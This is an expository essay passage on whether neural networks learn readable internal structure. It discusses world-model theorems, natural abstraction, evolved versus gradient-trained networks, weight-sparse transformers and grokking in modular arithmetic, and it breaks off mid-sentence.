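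Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether trained networks learn something like tensor products on their own. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols, each drawn from a set of 20. The training set had 40,000 of the 64 million possible sequences, so memorizing it would have covered fewer than one in a thousand. All the networks reached perfect accuracy. They then fitted a tensor-product formula to each network's internal state and replaced the real state with the formula's version. The networks still gave the right answer 99.97% of the time on average.

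Zhang and McCoy also studied language models with 8 to 20 billion weights as they read sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the models' internal states at the full stop, and for more than 90% in models built to represent text as lists of numbers. These figures measure how closely the formula matches the states, which is weaker evidence than replacing the states with the formula's output. Zhang and McCoy also chose the fillers and roles themselves, and every sentence had the same form.

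The result counts against the claim that networks have no movable parts. It is less informative about systematicity, because random sequences put every symbol in every position many times during training. A stricter test would be to train a network on sentences where a word appears only as a subject, then check whether the network can handle that word as an object.

### The good regulator theorem

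A second group of arguments is based on control instead of language. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. If the title were literally true, a network that controlled a robot well would have to be a model of the robot and its surroundings.

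*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must be deterministic, meaning that it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby call this assignment of actions to states a model, but it can assign the same action to every state. Suppose a room stays at a steady temperature in all weather as long as its window is shut. The best regulator always keeps the window shut, so its behavior is deterministic but contains no information about the weather.

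Richens and colleagues therefore do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a world model. The criticism seems right for anyone who wants to know what is inside a network, because a list of responses does not necessarily let anyone predict what an action will do, and a world model should. A theorem with a stronger conclusion has to assume more about the agent than success at a single fixed task.

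### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue many different goals in the same environment. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

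A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "get to the kitchen at some point, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step". The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, $n$. A goal can also include two alternative sequences, in which case the agent succeeds if it completes either one. The agent's failure rate, $\delta$, is the most its chance of success can fall short of the best possible agent's, as a fraction of the best agent's chance. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.25$ must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The same limit applies to every goal up to depth $n$.

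The proof shows how to work out the probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it with probability $P$, and someone who doesn't know $P$ wants to learn it from the agent.

1. The questioner sets an either-or goal. The agent can take one particular first action, then try the door 50 times and open it at most $k$ times. Or it can take a different first action, then try the door 50 times and open it more than $k$ times.
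2. The agent's first action reveals which alternative it is attempting. It cannot affect how often the door opens, so to do well it has to choose the likelier one.
3. The questioner repeats this with larger values of $k$ until the agent switches to "at most $k$". Dividing that value by 50 gives an estimate of $P$.

If $P$ is 0.5, the chance of at most 24 successes is about 44%, so a perfect agent bets on more than 24. The chance of at most 25 is about 56%, so the agent switches to betting on at most 25, and the estimate is 25/50, or 0.5. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ may choose an alternative that is only half as likely as the other. It could switch anywhere from 23 to 27, which gives an estimate between 0.46 and 0.54.

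Each try at the door uses two subgoals, one for going back and pushing and one for the outcome. With the first action, 50 tries make a goal of depth 101. The general theorem guarantees that the error in the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $n = 101$, the limit is about 0.07 when $\delta = 0$ and 0.10 when $\delta = 0.5$. The errors in the door example are smaller than these limits because the proof uses an inequality that holds for every value of $P$ and $\delta$ but is loose for most of them. Even an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which might succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, would reveal $P$ to within 0.07 if it could pursue goals of depth 1,001.

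The theorem does not require the agent to know about rare events. If the door opened only one time in a hundred, the chance of no successes in 50 tries would be about 61%. A perfect agent would bet on "at most 0", and the questioner would conclude that the door never opens. The questioner would need longer goals to tell a rare event from an impossible one.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the method still worked well on average.

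However, these agents already had a world model, because the researchers had programmed them to estimate the probabilities and plan with those estimates. The method used only the agents' choices, not the stored estimates, so the experiment supports the claim that choices can reveal a model. It provides no evidence about whether a network without a built-in model would form one.

### What the theorem requires of an agent

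The result depends on goals with several steps. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider agents whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If it always presses the left button to turn on a light, an observer can infer that the left button is at least as likely to work as the right one, but both might work 90% of the time, or only 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot put any limit on these probabilities from the agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect.

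The first theorem applies only to systems that pursue a sequence of subgoals, which limits what the argument can show about neural networks in general. It does not cover a network that labels photographs, for example. Face recognition could work by direct fit even if every robot with long-term goals had to have a world model.

In an earlier theorem, from 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, a record of what causes what. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always rise and fall together. An agent can plan in this room if it knows how its actions affect the pair. If someone installs a faulty thermometer, the agent also needs to know that the temperature causes the reading and not the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments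 requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

These theorems conflict with a view that the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended in a 1991 paper, *Intelligence without representation*. Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a robot could keep sensing and reacting to it without needing an internal map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that systems trained without an explicit model have since learned a wide range of tasks, which largely supports Brooks. But they argue that such systems must still learn how the world behaves, so there is little to gain from trying to avoid that work.

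The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The either-or goals force the agent to commit with its first action, before it has touched the door. An agent that could push the door ten times before choosing would do nearly as well with no prior knowledge of $P$, and Brooks recommended this kind of observation. The theorem is most relevant to agents that must succeed on the first attempt, for instance because a mistake would be fatal. Brooks also denied the need for *explicit* representations, while the theorem concerns information that someone could infer from an agent's choices.

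### A recoverable model need not be a stored one

A lookup table could satisfy the theorem. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, including the many that are zero. For goals with 50 tries, a table of about 100,000 entries could list the right first action for every either-or question. Another 400 entries could give the next move from any state towards any other. An agent that followed these tables would do as well as possible on all the goals used in the proof, and a questioner could recover all the probabilities to within the theorem's limit. Yet the tables would contain only actions, not probabilities, and the agent would never calculate an action's effects.

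Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one, for instance to plan. The theorem covers every architecture because it does not depend on what is inside the agent. It would apply to a planner with a neat table of probabilities, a network with the same information spread over a billion weights, and Block's machine if it were adapted to open doors.

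Changing an inner state, the test that separates the two odd-ones devices, could also distinguish these agents. If an agent stores $P$ in one place and uses it, changing the stored value from 0.5 to 0.8 should move its switching point from about 25 to about 40 and alter its choices for every $k$ in between, whereas changing one entry in the lookup table would alter one choice.

Practical limits make an enormous table unlikely in a real network, just as they do for long conversations. The number of possible goals grows very quickly with their depth, while the number of transition probabilities stays the same. A network with limited memory, trained on a small share of those goals, would therefore be much more likely to store something closer to the probabilities. This argument depends on efficiency and doesn't follow from the theorem, which has no term for memory or training data. Even a compact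 model could also take a form that no person could follow.

The theorem still goes further than older results in decision theory. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts *as if* they had definite beliefs and were maximising some quantity. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign such beliefs even to a policy that picks its actions at random. In Quine's terms, those beliefs would fit the behaviour without guiding it. The newer theorem recovers facts about the environment itself, so a competent agent must at least have got that information somewhere. Researchers have also reported signs of world models inside networks trained to play board games, whose inner states they can examine directly.

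### Whether different learners find the same concepts

Some researchers expect the structure to be readable because they think the way the world is organised makes certain concepts useful to any learner. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. According to the hypothesis, most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away, and the rest can be summarised briefly. For example, the pressure of a gas on the walls of its container depends on the temperature and density, and hardly at all on where each molecule is. Any learner that needs to predict the pressure would benefit from tracking temperature and density. If human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, trained networks should contain many of the same ones.

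Lillicrap and Kording used the gas to make the opposite point, that brains have no such simple description. Both points could be right, because the hypothesis concerns the world the system learns about. A brain or network might have no short overall description and still contain an identifiable representation of temperature.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues suggested a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Simon and colleagues present evidence that language models become more like image models as they improve, which lends the hypothesis some support. If every good network ended up with much the same representation, researchers who learned to read one could read the others more easily.

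Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, looked for convergence within language models. They chose 18 concepts, including the greatest common divisor and the logical step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". They wrote examples of each as prose in English, Chinese and French, as Python code, in mathematical notation and as structured steps, and gave the 324 examples to five models with 1.6 to 8 billion weights. A simple classifier trained to recognise the concepts in one form could often recognise them in another. Its accuracy averaged 33% to 60%, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

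Yuan and Su then averaged each concept's inner states over all six forms and extracted the ten directions in which the averages differed most. The five models closely resembled one another along these directions, even though they came from different families. Yuan and Su also took the inner state produced by one form of a concept and inserted it while the model was reading another form. About half of the model's ten most likely next words stayed the same when they replaced the whole state, compared with 90 to 96% when they replaced only the ten directions, out of 1,600 to 4,096.

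That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because replacing a small part of a state would leave most of the output unchanged even if the part did nothing. Deleting the ten directions disrupted the models in a targeted way, which more strongly suggests that the directions contribute to the output.

The convergence is only partial, since an item's form affected the models' inner states much more than its concept did. Inserting a whole state from English prose into mathematics preserved 65 to 73% of the most likely words, while inserting one into code preserved only 16 to 22%. Yuan and Su suggest the difference arises because prose and mathematics both state a piece of reasoning, while code lists steps to carry out.

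The method has a larger drawback as evidence that networks find human concepts. The researchers picked the 18 concepts and averaged the states by concept, so they could only find directions that separate ideas people already have. All five models had also learned from text that people wrote, so their agreement could come from the writers' shared concepts rather than the structure of the world. A better test of natural abstraction would be to study learners that had seen no human language and search for their concepts without a preset list.

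### What success in biology suggests

The argument from evolution also has an optimistic version. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) accept that gradient descent does not favor networks that people can understand. They reply that natural selection did not favor understandable organisms either, and that cells, genes and brains must once have looked just as hopeless. Biologists nonetheless built sciences to study them, and now understand the core principles well enough to intervene in living systems.

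Gurnee and colleagues offer a reason for this success. Organisms have limited energy and space, and must build everything from the same few kinds of molecule. These constraints favour recurring solutions, which the biologist Uri Alon has studied as the design principles of biological circuits. In the feed-forward loop, a common pattern in gene networks, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z responds only when both are active. Because Y takes time to build up, a brief signal from X fades before Z responds, so the loop filters out short disturbances. Like the genetic code, the loop is easy to learn, and a student who knows it can recognise it in another organism. Biologists have also asked why evolution so often produces separate modules.

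Neural networks also have constraints, including their number of weights and the operations their architecture allows. Gurnee and colleagues looked for readable units in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained probes to detect more than 100 properties of text from only a few units at a time. Some single units matched a property closely. One was active on French text, and setting it to zero made the smallest model 8% worse at predicting French while barely affecting its predictions of other text. Another responded to the word "return" only in Go code.

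Other units did not match human categories. One that seemed to detect passive verbs also responded to neighbouring prepositions. Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's categories will be convenient or familiar. They also say they cannot prove that the French unit responds only to French, because it might respond to something else so rare that nobody has noticed.

The comparison with biology has limits, because the closest counterpart of a large network is a brain, which biologists understand much less well than the circuits within a cell. But researchers can measure every number in a network exactly and repeat any experiment as often as they like. Gurnee and colleagues think people could fully interpret neural networks with as much effort as biology has required.

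However, scarcity may not help people interpret networks the way it helped biologists. Language has far more useful features than a model has units, so each unit in the early layers of these models serves many unrelated purposes, which is called superposition. For example, no single unit stood for "social security", but the combined activity of three units, each of which also responded to many other things, identified the phrase almost perfectly. Here the shortage of units produced an efficient code that is harder to read. Larger models have more units, but they did not simply become clearer, because while some features gained a unit of their own, others split into finer features.

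## Whether the training process decides how readable the result is

The conditions under which a system develops may affect how well people can understand it, as the contrasting effects of scarcity suggest. Researchers can test this by changing the search method while keeping the task the same.

### An evolved circuit that engineers could not explain

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The circuit had to give one steady output for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells whose functions and connections users can change. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a 10 by 10 block of cells and described each candidate circuit with 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, which allowed $2^{1800}$ possible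 circuits, or about $10^{542}$.

Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each one into the chip and scored how well the chip's output separated the tones. The better strings produced mutated offspring. After thousands of generations, one circuit could do the task. An engineer would normally have used a clock, whose regular ticks can time an incoming wave, but Thompson supplied none. A cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so the circuit somehow measured times far longer than its cells' response times.

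Thompson held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Fixing many of them made no difference, but fixing a few made the circuit perform worse, even though no path of connections linked them to the output. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) describes these cells as parts that look unnecessary to the human eye but were essential. They presumably affected their neighbours through physical effects that a wiring diagram would not show, such as interactions through the shared power supply. Later analysis answered some practical questions about the circuit but left parts of its inner workings unexplained.

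Engineers usually design digital circuits so that these physical effects don't matter. They treat every signal as 0 or 1 and use a clock to set when it is read, so they can reason about the circuit using logic alone. Thompson removed such restrictions to see what evolution would produce without them. He also scored the circuits on a single chip, so nothing penalised a solution for depending on that chip's peculiarities, and the final circuit worked less well in a different part of the same chip.

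Like Wolfram's automata, Thompson's circuit is good evidence that a search without a planner can produce something very obscure. But the obscurity came largely from what the search was free to exploit. The circuit was also harder to explain than a neural network in one respect, because its 1,800 bits did not fully determine what it would do, while a network's weights and arithmetic fully determine its output.

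### Changing goals and costly connections

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved simulated circuits made of simple logic gates. The circuits had four inputs, and there were two possible goals:

$$(X \oplus Y)\ \text{and}\ (Z \oplus W), \qquad (X \oplus Y)\ \text{or}\ (Z \oplus W),$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or. When the goal stayed the same throughout, evolution found circuits that worked but had no clear parts. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits came to have one part for each exclusive-or and another that combined the two results.

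A circuit with separate parts can adapt to the other goal by changing only the last part. A tangled circuit may need changes in many places, so its descendants tend to lose out after each switch. Kashtan and Alon found that random changes of goal did not seem to be enough to produce separate parts. The two goals had to share subproblems, and the experimenters had chosen goals that did.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved small neural networks towards a fixed goal. The networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether both sides showed certain patterns. Networks selected only for accuracy did not divide into clear parts. When selection also favoured fewer connections, many networks split into one part for the left pixels and one for the right. Networks selected this way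 were also more accurate on average and adapted faster to new tasks. Connections between the two sides contribute little before the final step, so selection for fewer connections tends to remove them.

Nobody designed the parts in either experiment, and the networks were not selected for modularity. The lack of a planner therefore does not imply the lack of a readable plan, even under blind variation and selection. However, the parts matched subproblems that the experimenters had built into the tasks, and a network can have clear parts whose inner workings nobody understands.

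### The same skull from two networks

These experiments compare systems that solved a task under different pressures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison, between two networks that produce the same output for every possible input. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, and the other was trained by gradient descent.

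A separate small network draws each Picbreeder picture by computing every pixel's colour from its horizontal position $x$, vertical position $y$ and distance from the centre. Researchers can also draw a picture for each unit inside the network, by colouring every position according to how active the unit is there. They can therefore see everything each unit does, which is impossible for a language model because it has far too many possible inputs.

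Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes Picbreeder, a site that Kenneth Stanley created with his students. Visitors saw 15 similar pictures and usually clicked on the one they found most interesting, and the site then showed mutated versions of it. They could also publish their pictures for others to continue from. Stanley was breeding an alien face when its round eyes happened to move down and look like wheels, so he turned it into a sports car. The networks that produced the pictures began small and gained units and connections over the generations.

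One line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that generates the skull into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, which had the same layers and activation functions but started from random weights, on the skull's 65,536 pixels for 100,000 steps. The second network produced a skull that looks identical to the first.

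The units inside the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues through the later ones. Some units show the overall shape of the skull, and others correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The network's units produce only 24 distinct pictures. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches that look little like a skull, and the left and right sides do not match until the final output, after 12 layers.

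Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In an evolved picture of an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the gradient-trained networks mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers picked examples that showed both kinds of network at their best and published the complete set so that others could check their choice.

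Symmetry can survive such changes because some Picbreeder units use the function $2e^{-x^2}-1$, which is about 0.56 at both $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$. If later units get the horizontal position only through such a unit, everything they draw is symmetric, whatever their weights, so changing a weight can alter both eyes together. A network that draws the two sides through separate calculations can also match them perfectly, but a change to one calculation will not affect the other side.

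Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation a unified factored representation. It has one mechanism for each regularity, such as symmetry, and separate mechanisms for things that can vary independently, such as the mouth and the eyes. In a fractured entangled representation, several disconnected mechanisms do the same job, and each interferes with unrelated ones. They compare such a representation to a program full of copy-pasted code. They hypothesise that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to become fractured and entangled.

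Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network was well organised in some other way, with each feature spread over a combination of units. They recombined each layer's units into the directions along which its activity varied most, and the patterns were still disorderly. They also got fractured results with standard ReLU units, so the unusual activation functions were not the cause. These checks do not rule out every hidden order, but they make it much less likely that the disorder comes only from looking at units one by one.

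### Why the evolved skull was better organised

The algorithm may not be the main reason evolution seems to do better than gradient descent in this comparison. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human visitors, with finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the original networks. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that pursuing a fixed target matters more than whether the search uses gradients.

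"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" suggests that the order of discoveries mattered. In the ancestry of the Picbreeder skull, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and a face with eyes and a mouth came next. Later mutations modified a network that already drew both sides with the same mechanism. Gradient descent instead trained a network directly on the finished image, and the error function gave no extra reward for finding symmetry first.

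People also chose the pictures, so intelligence guided the selection. Many people are drawn to symmetry and recognisable objects, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that visitors also had some sense of which pictures would lead to interesting descendants. Visitors were not judging the networks' inner units, but their choices could have favoured good organisation indirectly, because a network whose mutations produced varied, coherent faces would have been more rewarding to breed than one whose mutations produced a mess. Picbreeder is an example of readable structure that nobody designed, but it is poor evidence for what unguided selection would produce.

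The domain is also very small. Each network draws one picture, and the paper closely examines three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple). Earlier research had already found that Picbreeder networks were unusually well organised. The skull networks also cannot be tested on new cases, because the training data include the whole image.

Kumar and colleagues also look for signs of this problem in language models, though the evidence there is less direct. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong all three times. They infer that it used different mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It might have learned a single way of adding, or its separate ways might all have become reliable. We can't tell which from its answers alone.

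### Training networks to have regular units

If a fixed target is the problem, adding a second objective might help. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a paper whose authors include Stanley, tried this with ordinary gradient descent. They trained a helper network, which they call a unified factored organizer or UFO, alongside the main one. The helper is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. In one version, it compresses the picture of a single unit, made of 65,536 numbers, into just two. The main network learns to reduce

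$$\text{task error} + \lambda \times \text{rebuilding error},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second objective. A regular pattern is easier to rebuild from two numbers than an irregular one, so training pushes the units towards regular patterns.

The helper also has to learn, but if it learned from everything, it would adapt to the irregular patterns and weaken the pressure to remove them. Sheppard and colleagues therefore trained it only on the quarter of each unit's picture that it already rebuilt best.

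They tested the method on the Picbreeder butterfly. With ordinary training, the units showed the same disorder Kumar and colleagues had found. With a helper, many units became symmetric or showed the butterfly's main shape. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Even so, gradient descent towards a fixed image had produced much more orderly units, so neither gradients nor fixed targets make a fractured result inevitable.

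The second test was division modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such networks often get all their training problems right early but do badly on the others until much later, when their accuracy on those rises suddenly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

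| Training | Steps to reach 99% on unseen problems (median) |
|---|---|
| With weight decay, no helper | 98,000 |
| With weight decay and the best helper | 8,000 |
| Without weight decay or a helper | 1,255,000 |
| Without weight decay, with the best helper | 11,000 |

Weight decay is a common setting that steadily shrinks the weights. Without it, two of the eight runs with the best helper failed to generalise within 4 million steps, and another type of helper succeeded in only one of eight. The table also leaves out the extra computation the helper needs at every step.

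Some of the benefit did not depend on the helper learning anything. In some versions, a helper with fixed random weights reduced the number of steps from 98,000 to between 33,000 and 41,000. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that passing everything through only two numbers may push the network to treat different problems in the same few ways.

This evidence about readability is indirect, because the researchers did not test whether people could explain the faster division networks better than the slower ones, and a person may not understand a pattern that another network can compress. The butterfly is better evidence of readability, though it rests on visual inspection of a few small networks.

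### Transformers that separate independent parts

Other experiments suggest that ordinary training can produce well-separated structure without a helper. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built a stream of data from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. They replaced each of the $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ possible combinations with a single arbitrary label, so nothing in a label showed that it stood for five symbols. They then trained small transformers to predict the next label.

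A good predictor has to keep track of what the earlier labels reveal about each process. Suppose there are two towns, and the weather in each can be sunny, cloudy or wet. A table of probabilities for both towns together has nine entries that add up to 1, so eight of them can vary freely. If the towns are independent, two numbers for each town are enough, or four in all. For five processes of this size, the joint form needs

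$$3^5 - 1 = 242$$

numbers, while the factored form needs

$$5 \times (3 - 1) = 10.$$

The trained transformers used something very close to the factored form. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their inner states, whereas the joint form would have needed 135. The five processes occupied almost separate sets of directions. Larger transformers, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results, so lack of space does not explain why the transformers used the factored form.

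Shai and colleagues also replaced some of the labels with random ones. Because the network had no sure way to identify the real labels, the best estimates of the five processes now depended on one another, and keeping them separate lost useful information. The transformers' representations nonetheless shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level. When the noise was strong, they later expanded into more dimensions and the predictions improved. At a noise level of 20%, they stayed close to the factored form. This suggests that training, at least early on, favours separate estimates even when they make predictions slightly worse.

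Shai and colleagues present their work as a reason for representational optimism, Kumar and colleagues' name for the belief that networks develop good inner structure as their performance improves. But Shai's team built the data from parts they had chosen, so they knew what to look for. To find each part, they varied one process while holding the other four fixed, which nobody can do with ordinary text. They acknowledge that finding unknown parts will require new tools.

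### Why the two results may be compatible

The two experiments gave the networks very different data. A single picture of a skull doesn't show the mouth changing while the rest stays the same, so a network that learns only from that picture has no evidence that the height of the mouth can vary separately. The evolved network's ancestors drew other pictures, and people chose among their variations. In Shai and colleagues' data, by contrast, the five processes vary separately over a huge number of sequences, and representing them separately saves more than 200 dimensions.

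This doesn't fully explain the missing symmetry, since the symmetry is visible in the skull. But the trained network had enough weights to draw the two sides separately, and sharing weights between them did not in itself lower its training error. Van Rossem and Saxe's network, which was trained to tell whether a sequence had an odd number of ones, likewise formed its two-state rule only when it had enough examples and small enough starting weights.

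Sheppard and colleagues suggest that language models may similarly have unified structure for topics that are well covered in the training data and fractured structure for topics that are not. Kumar and colleagues propose testing the effect of more data directly by training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it starts to treat symmetry as a single regularity. They also point out that more examples might just produce more disorder with a lower error. Until researchers do such experiments, the amount of data is only a plausible explanation of the difference.

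The studies also measured different things. Shai and colleagues measured how information about the five processes is arranged in a network's inner states. Kumar and colleagues looked mainly at how a picture is built up from layer to layer and how it changes when the weights change. A transformer could represent five processes separately and still update each of them through convoluted, redundant steps.

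### Starting from a readable algorithm

Engineers who want a readable network can begin with a procedure they already understand. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, did this for recognising textures in images. They set a network's starting weights so that it carried out a known algorithm, which measures statistical properties of an image at different scales and orientations. They then trained it on real images while limiting how far the weights could move:

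$$\lVert \Theta - \Theta_0 \rVert \le R,$$

where $\Theta_0$ is the list of starting weights, $\Theta$ is the trained list and $R$ is the largest distance allowed. A small $R$ keeps the network close to the known algorithm, and a larger one gives it more freedom to fit the data. They also prove that, under certain conditions, their upper limit on the gap between training error and true error grows in proportion to $R$.

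With this method, people put the rule in, so they can use it only where someone already knows an algorithm that nearly works. Nobody has a suitable algorithm for tasks such as predicting text. The trained network also keeps its interpretation only roughly, because small changes to many weights can add up to a different computation.

### Transformers with few connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson's penalty on connections has a counterpart in language models. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest values in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit then had only a few connections,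 which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

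The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and people can follow all of it. In the first layer, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer has an attention head, which is the part of a transformer that copies information between positions. It uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type, and the network then predicts the matching mark. Nobody wrote this procedure, but people can state it as a rule and use it to predict behaviour.

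A second circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 40 symbols give the same average as one among 20, so the model should confuse a long nested list with a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that it would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Correctly predicting unexpected mistakes is stronger evidence for their explanation than accounting only for right answers. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

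These were favourable cases, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple. They spent about a day on each. In the third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, they could read the two main steps but described the circuit as only partly untangled. They accept that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

For models of a given total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and easier to read, but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could improve both circuit size and predictions by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. However, they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability. They conclude that such models are unlikely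 ever to match the most capable systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still lists the size limit and the extra computation as obstacles.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its inner states and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example, about predicting colons in code, worked less well. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

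A replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gives a reason for caution about the circuit sizes. It found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three language tasks, and a weaker, less consistent result on the third. But the search for small circuits also succeeded on a nonsense task, in which the right word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". The search can evidently assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do. This is a problem with how researchers extract circuits, and it doesn't settle whether sparse training itself makes networks more readable.

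One way to avoid that problem is to study individual weights without first cutting out a circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) did this for Gao and colleagues' code model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make many single weights meaningful, though a behaviour can still depend on many weights at once.

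## Whether generalising to new cases requires a rule

Direct fit predicts that a trained network will contain no compact procedure, even for a task that has one. Arithmetic is a good test because people know the rule and can list every possible problem, including those the network wasn't trained on.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, so the numbers start again from 0 after 112. For example, 50 + 100 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems, and the network trained on 30% of them. It received each number as an arbitrary label, with nothing to show that 51 comes after 50.

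Copying the answer to a similar problem fails here, as it does in the odd-ones task. If two problems have the same first number but different second numbers, their answers always differ, so a learner that answered 50 + 100 by looking up 50 + 99 would be wrong. The network memorised its training problems within about 1,400 passes through them but did badly on problems it hadn't seen. After roughly 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. Sheppard and colleagues later used a helper network to speed up this delayed generalisation, or grokking.

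Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It works as if on a clock face with 113 places, where each number $n$ sits $k \times n$ places round from the top, for some whole number $k$ called the frequency. At frequency 14, the number 50 goes 700 places round, which is six full turns and 22 places more. The number 100 ends up at place 44. Adding the two angles gives place 66, where 37 sits.

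The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and it adds angles with a formula from school trigonometry. If $w$ stands for $2\pi k/113$, then

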